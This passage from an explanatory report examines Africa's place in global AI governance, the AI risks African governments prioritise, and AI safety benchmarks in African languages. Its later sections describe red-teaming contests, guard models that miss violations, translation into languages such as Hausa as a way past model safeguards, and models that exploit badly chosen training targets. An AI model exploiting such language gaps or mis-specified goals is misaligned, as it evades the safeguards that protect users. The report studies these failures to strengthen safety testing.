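- a global system of redress for people harmed by AI from another country;
- travel money, and sessions in places that Africans can easily reach.

In its submission, the Observatory asks the Dialogue to avoid detailed, prescriptive rules so that African countries can design their own, but it also asks the UN to mandate enforceable minimum standards. These requests are compatible if the list of standards is short, but a body without enforcement powers could not deliver them either way. The Observatory is frank about African failings, including a pattern of projects starting from nothing, running out of money and collapsing. It is more generous to Smart Africa's Africa AI Council, which it describes as "already working" and deserving of investment, although the Council had produced little beyond meetings.

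Some of these requests already have an answer. The Dialogue will next meet in New York in May 2027, according to the International Telecommunication Union, so it will again be held in an expensive city in a rich country. The computing fund has no funding. The Panel's full report in 2027 will show whether it takes up regional assessments.

### Kagame's commission

On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, the AI for Good Global Commission held its first meeting, also in Geneva. The International Telecommunication Union convenes it, and Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, co-chairs it with Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) described it as an attempt to connect the executives who build advanced AI with political leaders. According to its *About Us* page, the Commission meets once a year and issues "calls to action" on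 trust, access and the use of AI against global problems; it has no power to enforce them.

*Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission* (Whitehead, 2026) counts eight African members, but the number depends on who counts as African. On the list of 44 founding members published by ITEdgeNews, five people represent African governments or the AU: Kagame, the AU's infrastructure commissioner, and ministers from Namibia, Nigeria and Togo. A sixth runs MTN, an African telecoms company. Three more Africans bring the total to nine but hold posts elsewhere: Manyika at Google, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala of Nigeria at the World Trade Organization, and Khaled El-Enany of Egypt at UNESCO.

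Rwanda, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo make up half of the eight national governments on the Commission, a better position than Africa had at any of the summits. But 27 of the 44 members come from companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Anthropic. In an open letter, ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026), more than 45 organisations and experts asked for proper representation of civil society and universities. Kagame, the AU commissioner and the head of the International Telecommunication Union already sit together on Smart Africa's board.

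In *Another Commission for Global AI Governance*, Munga (2026), a specialist in African technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, asks what the Commission can deliver that the other UN bodies cannot. Munga notes that four UN bodies and forums on AI and digital policy met in Geneva that July with similar agendas. The Commission is modeled on the Broadband Commission, which produced more than 70 recommendations over 15 years and helped start a project to connect schools to the internet, but missed several of its targets, including getting everyone online. According to figures Munga cites, only 36% of Africans use the internet, well below the half that the AU's strategy reported.

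Munga still sees an opening for Africa, which has the largest group of policymakers on the Commission and could use it to press shared priorities. Munga would also like the Commission to turn the Panel's findings into practical responses and use its corporate members to raise money. Fundraising looks the most useful of these because the other UN bodies lack money, but the companies have so far promised only to attend. Africa's yearly shortfall in infrastructure finance is between $68 billion and $100 billion, and Munga confirms that the $60 billion Africa AI Fund announced in Kigali had yet to take off. Kagame said at the launch that success would depend on cooperation between governments and business, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

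### Africa's share of the seats

Two possible standards for a fair share are Africa's share of UN member states (28%) and its share of the world's people (about 18%). The table shows how many places each standard would give Africa, rounded to whole places and using Whitehead's count for the Commission.

| Body | African places | Share | Places at 28% | Places at 18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration (countries) | 3 of 28 | 11% | 8 | 5 |
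| Safety institute network | 1 of 10 | 10% | 3 | 2 |
| UN Advisory Body | 6 of 39 | 15% | 11 | 7 |
| UN Scientific Panel | 8 of 40 | 20% | 11 | 7 |
| AI for Good Global Commission | 8 of 44 | 18% | 12 | 8 |

Africa is better represented in the UN's bodies than in the two groups that began with invitations, and its share of the Scientific Panel is slightly higher than its share of world population. No body's African membership reaches 28%, the continent's share of UN member states. That standard suits meetings of governments, where states are formally equal, better than a panel of scientists.

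The percentages for Africa as a whole obscure how unevenly the places were spread among its countries. The 14 African places on the Advisory Body and the Scientific Panel went to people from ten countries, and the other 44 countries had no members on either body. Without the members whose main posts were in Europe or North America, the African share of both bodies falls to about 10%.

A count of seats also does not measure how much each one matters. Kenya's single seat in the safety institute network gives its officials a say in shared guidance on testing advanced models. A member of the Commission attends one meeting a year and helps draft its calls to action.

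## Which AI risks African governments and researchers put first

African governments talk about AI mainly as a way to develop their economies. When they discuss its risks, they usually mean harms that already occur, such as disinformation or loss of privacy. African researchers pay more attention to risk but disagree about which to put first: dependence on foreign companies, the harm that ordinary AI systems do where institutions are weak, or catastrophes that frontier AI might cause.

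### What governments stress

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, examined 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten African governments and the AU issued between 2023 and 2026, as well as the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the AU. They read every document in full and rated by hand how much it stressed development and how prominent safety was, counting ethics and governance as part of safety.

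All 13 national strategies scored "high" for development. Nigeria, for example, links AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. Safety scores varied. Morocco and Nigeria scored "high", while Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia scored "low". The table compares safety scores for governments whose strategies and public statements both appear in the study.

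| Government | Safety in its strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |

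Four governments gave safety less prominence in public statements than in their strategies, and only South Africa gave it more. The gap is widest for Ethiopia, whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". Speeches are probably the better guide to what leaders care about, because a strategy can include safeguards that no ministry has the staff to carry out.

Morocco is the most cautious of these governments, and the only one whose speeches did not score "high" for development. Its National Human Rights Council has also asked AI developers, in a published report, to build human rights protections into their systems from the start, according to Segun and colleagues.

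Governments mostly mention disinformation, privacy, bias, cybercrime and job losses. Iluobe and Selvan call these risks "proximate" and find almost no sustained attention to "structural" risks, which include concentrated power, technological dependence and advanced systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. This finding overstates the neglect of technological dependence. Iluobe and Selvan themselves report that Kenya's strategy discusses data colonialism and the power of platforms, and AU ministers made sovereignty the main theme of their April 2026 communiqué. The finding is more convincing on advanced systems that escape human control, which African leaders seldom mention.

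The study also draws on only 35 texts from 11 sources, about three each, so a single speech could change a government's score. It leaves out speeches that mention AI only in passing, and some other material because of language and translation problems. Its scores measure what governments say, which may differ from what they do.

Evidence on what African governments do comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, compiled by a South African research centre where several of Segun's co-authors work. Segun and colleagues draw on its first edition to report that only 11 of 41 African states (26.8%) showed any activity on AI safety. But researchers collected the data between November 2021 and November 2023, before the AU adopted its strategy or Kenya joined the safety institute network.

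A second edition, with data up to September 2025, came out in July 2026. Africa averaged 22 points out of 100, against about 35 worldwide, according to African Wireless Communications' *AI is advancing faster than governments can protect people* (2026). Nigeria scored highest on the continent, with 46. The published summary has no newer figure to compare with the 11 of 41, but it supports the view that governments put development first. African governments had implemented 66% of their policy frameworks on labour and skills, and only 20% of those on ethics and sustainability.

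### Is safety a luxury?

Poverty is the most obvious explanation for this pattern. On this argument, a country can afford to spend on AI safety only after it has paid for clinics, schools and power lines, because spending scarce money on a distant or uncertain danger leaves less for needs that are certain. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has gone further, saying that Africa should not even talk about AI while people lack electricity.

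Iluobe and Selvan grant that the argument has some merit, but they reply that many of the dangers are already present. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and automated accounts inflamed ethnic tensions, and OpenAI has banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write comments aimed at influencing Ghana's presidential election. They also argue that the choice between safety and growth is partly political, because large technology companies help decide which issues governments treat as urgent.

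The first answer is strong, but it covers only present harm and gives a health ministry no reason to pay for research on misaligned models. The second explains why governments might neglect safety but doesn't show that they are wrong to. Iluobe and Selvan also make a better argument for acting early, which is that decisions about infrastructure and standards are hard to reverse. Some precautions are also cheap. For instance, a ministry could refuse to buy a medical chatbot until the seller has tested it in the languages patients speak.

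### Dependence and digital colonisation

Digital colonisation is the charge that foreign companies take African data and impose their own systems while local capacity does not grow. In a January 2024 UN News interview, *AI expert warns of 'digital colonization' in Africa*, Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, the Senegalese member of the UN Advisory Body, called it the biggest threat from AI. He said that multinationals own most of the data generated in Africa and keep their infrastructure elsewhere, and that most African AI experts work abroad. Local firms may then never get the chance to build alternatives. He also feared that companies would use Africans as "guinea pigs" for poorly understood technologies, including implants, but gave no example.

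The best argument for putting dependence first is that a country has trouble addressing other AI risks when it doesn't control the technology. If a foreign company owns the data, the model and the computers, a government can complain about a biased system but cannot correct it. Africa has little computing power of its own and only 2% of the world's data centres, as Segun and colleagues report. Foreign companies are now filling the gap. Huawei plans to invest $430 million in African data centres, while Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42 have announced a $1 billion programme in Kenya. Dependence also raises security concerns. A 2020 report accused China of spying on the AU's headquarters through the building's cameras, which China denied.

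But local control does not necessarily protect citizens. Activists in Zimbabwe fear that the authorities will use facial recognition cameras in Bulawayo for surveillance. Activists in Uganda have raised the same worry about similar cameras, which police said had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. In 2022 Nigeria's government sought access to Twitter's systems that would have let it delete posts. A rule that keeps data inside a country takes power away from foreign companies, but it may make the data easier for that country's police to reach. Countries that want digital sovereignty therefore also need courts and regulators that can restrain the state.

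### Harm from ordinary systems

Orembo divides AI risk into two kinds. Model risk comes from what a model can do, such as deceive people or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risk comes from using a system in a particular society, where it may exclude people, enable surveillance or fail in a local language. A model that passes every test for dangerous capabilities can still do harm in another country, because the people and institutions around it are different.

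Credit-scoring software that looks for payslips and bank records may reject a market trader who has always repaid loans. Segun and colleagues warn that such systems could entrench financial exclusion if they ignore Africa's large informal economy. They also cite an account from South Africa, which they call anecdotal, of lending software that rejected more applicants because its historical data excluded Black women. Orembo raises other risks, including digital identity schemes that citizens cannot realistically refuse, automated welfare systems with no appeal, and medical mistranslations like the one the UN Scientific Panel reported.

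Orembo's most persuasive point is that safety rules presuppose effective institutions. A company's transparency report can do some good where journalists read it, regulators can demand changes and victims can go to court, but it may achieve nothing where those institutions are weak. Orembo accepts that fears about frontier models are legitimate, but argues that ordinary systems already threaten the livelihoods of millions of people. Orembo doesn't estimate how many people these systems have harmed, and blames the lack of evidence partly on testing that leaves out African languages and conditions.

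Jantina De Vries raised a different objection at a University of Cape Town seminar in June 2025. If "safety" expands to include justice, work and exclusion, people may start treating political problems as technical ones, according to EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025). Making a credit model more accurate, for example, does not settle whether a state should guarantee informal workers access to finance.

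African governments can deal with many deployment risks at home. Thirty-six of the continent's 54 countries have data protection laws, though enforcement is often weak. But no African parliament can control what a laboratory in California builds, so protection from dangerous models depends on international agreement. This is also a good reason for diplomats to give more attention to model risk while national regulators handle deployment risks, though harm from ordinary systems is no less urgent.

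### What tests in African languages have found

Most safety tests are in English, and researchers have begun to measure how far the results hold in African languages. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) builds on a Google project in which 155 experts from six African countries, including health workers, teachers, religious leaders and lawyers, wrote difficult questions about sensitive subjects. The researchers used GPT-5 to turn some of the English questions into sets of five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond in each setting. Other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. The researchers translated the rules and conversations into African languages with Google Translate and kept ten of those languages for the final test.

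Fifteen models judged whether the assistant in each conversation had followed the rules. Eight were "guardian" models, which check another model's output before a user sees it, and seven were general-purpose models with downloadable weights. Each received an F1 score from 0 to 100, which falls when a model misses violations or raises false alarms.

The general-purpose models scored between 94 and 99 with everything in English, and between 65 and 81 with both the rules and the conversations in African languages. DeepSeek-3.1 did best in African languages, but its score still fell from 98.42 to 80.59. The guardian model NeMoGuard fell from 36.94 to 1.41. Of the 15 models, only PolyGuard did slightly better in African languages than in English, and it scored about 60 in both. The models made the fewest errors in Swahili, at 24%, and the most in Nyanja, a language of Malawi, at 44%.

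English tests therefore overstated how well nearly all these models would do, though it is less certain by how much. Native speakers checked only 20 translated samples in each of four languages, so poor translation may explain part of the drop. Models wrote the conversations, so the scores also don't measure how often real users come to harm.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found a much smaller gap for the best closed models. It tested models on safe and dangerous requests in ten African languages, with native speakers checking the translations. An AI judge scored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at 98.8 out of 100 for safety in English and 96.7 in African languages. Google's downloadable Gemma 4 31B fell from 87.5 to 68.5, and Meta's older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76.0 to 32.2. The judge was also an OpenAI model, which is a reason for some caution about OpenAI's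 lead.

Some models failed to help with dangerous requests only because their replies were garbled or incomplete. A simple test could count such a reply as a refusal and make the model look safer than it is. This accidental protection may disappear as models become more fluent, unless developers train them to refuse in those languages.

These results complicate the case for digital independence. A country can run downloadable models on its own computers, but the ones in this study were less safe in African languages than the best closed model. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged about 92 across safety, cultural understanding and language quality, while the best model adapted for African languages averaged about 56. But Azime and colleagues trained a small filter for African languages that competes with models up to 30 times its size, so African laboratories could build some useful safeguards without vast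 computing power.

A third collection, GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, contains 4,216 prompts that repeatedly caused models to behave unsafely. They came from a contest supported by GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, in which participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts. Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba make up 69% of the final set. The organisers kept only the attacks that worked, so the collection is useful for testing new models but does not show how often models fail in ordinary use.

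### Preparing for severe risks from frontier AI

Some African researchers, including Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), argue that the continent must also prepare for sudden, large-scale harm. Their paper, *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, defines a severe AI risk as one that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost a country 5% of its annual GDP. The harm must be sudden and one that would not have happened without frontier AI. Three of the paper's authors also worked on Segun's broader safety agenda, so the two camps overlap.

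They analyse each risk as a combination of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. A hazard is the source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets it do damage, and exposure is how much the two come into contact. Their example is the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955 and used much the same approach around the world. The hazard was the same everywhere, but African health systems were weaker and malaria affected large areas of the continent. The campaign succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa.

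Ireri and colleagues worry that AI developers will repeat this mistake. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of the 4.45 needed for universal health coverage. A clinic with one nurse may have nobody to catch a model's error that a second doctor might notice in a well-staffed hospital.

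Tests designed elsewhere may therefore not apply. Evaluators often study a model's answers without the staff, power supply and other services around it, and then assume that the result holds in other countries. A safety plan may count on a person to step in when an AI agent goes wrong, but that person can't do so if the internet connection fails. AI can also harm people who are offline, for instance when someone uses it to write incitement to violence and broadcasts it by radio. Orembo makes a similar argument about institutions, but Ireri and colleagues are concerned with failures that could kill thousands.

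They set their 5% threshold in response to the definitions that AI companies use. Anthropic's 2023 policy and OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the versions they cite, both refer to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The table applies the 5% threshold to the GDP figures in their paper and shows what a $200 billion loss would mean for each economy.

| Country | GDP | 5% of GDP | A $200 billion loss |
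|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | 1.5 times GDP |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million | 243 times GDP |
| Britain | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | 6% of GDP |

For Britain, the 5% rule gives almost the same figure as the companies' definitions, which suggests that those definitions suit a large, rich economy. Kenya could lose its entire annual output and the loss still wouldn't meet them. Laws in California and New York use a lower figure of $1 billion, which is well below Kenya's threshold but still more than the GDP of São Tomé and Príncipe.

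A lower financial threshold might change less than this comparison suggests. The companies also count deaths, so a disaster that killed thousands of Kenyans would already qualify. The 5% rule would matter most for a disaster that killed few people but ruined an economy, such as an attack on mobile money or the banks. A new definition also would not by itself make a company test its models under African conditions.

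Ireri and colleagues also ask whether Africa could produce its own forms of misalignment, in which a model does not do what people intend. They conclude that this is unlikely because developers everywhere use the same training methods and similar model designs, so a model that learns to exploit a badly chosen target will do so anywhere. African data and living conditions differ from those in most training data, but in their view this exposes flaws that the model already had. For example, a model might have learned a wrong goal that gave the same results as the right one during training, and unfamiliar conditions could then reveal the difference.

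If AI models have safety flaws that appear in African languages, AI companies have a selfish reason to test in Africa, which is a stronger argument to put to them than fairness alone. Anyone in the world could exploit a flaw that appears in Hausa by translating a request into that language, so tests in African settings would protect users elsewhere too.

The weakness of this case is that it rests on reasoning and historical comparison and does not estimate how likely such a disaster is in any African country. The definition also excludes slow harm, such as 1,000 deaths spread over a decade, and many of the harms Orembo describes are slow. Cost is another obstacle. Even second-hand, the hardware to run the largest downloadable models costs between $40,000 and $300,000 or more. Ireri and colleagues suggest using small models for routine tests and paying for the most capable ones only in complex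 cases.
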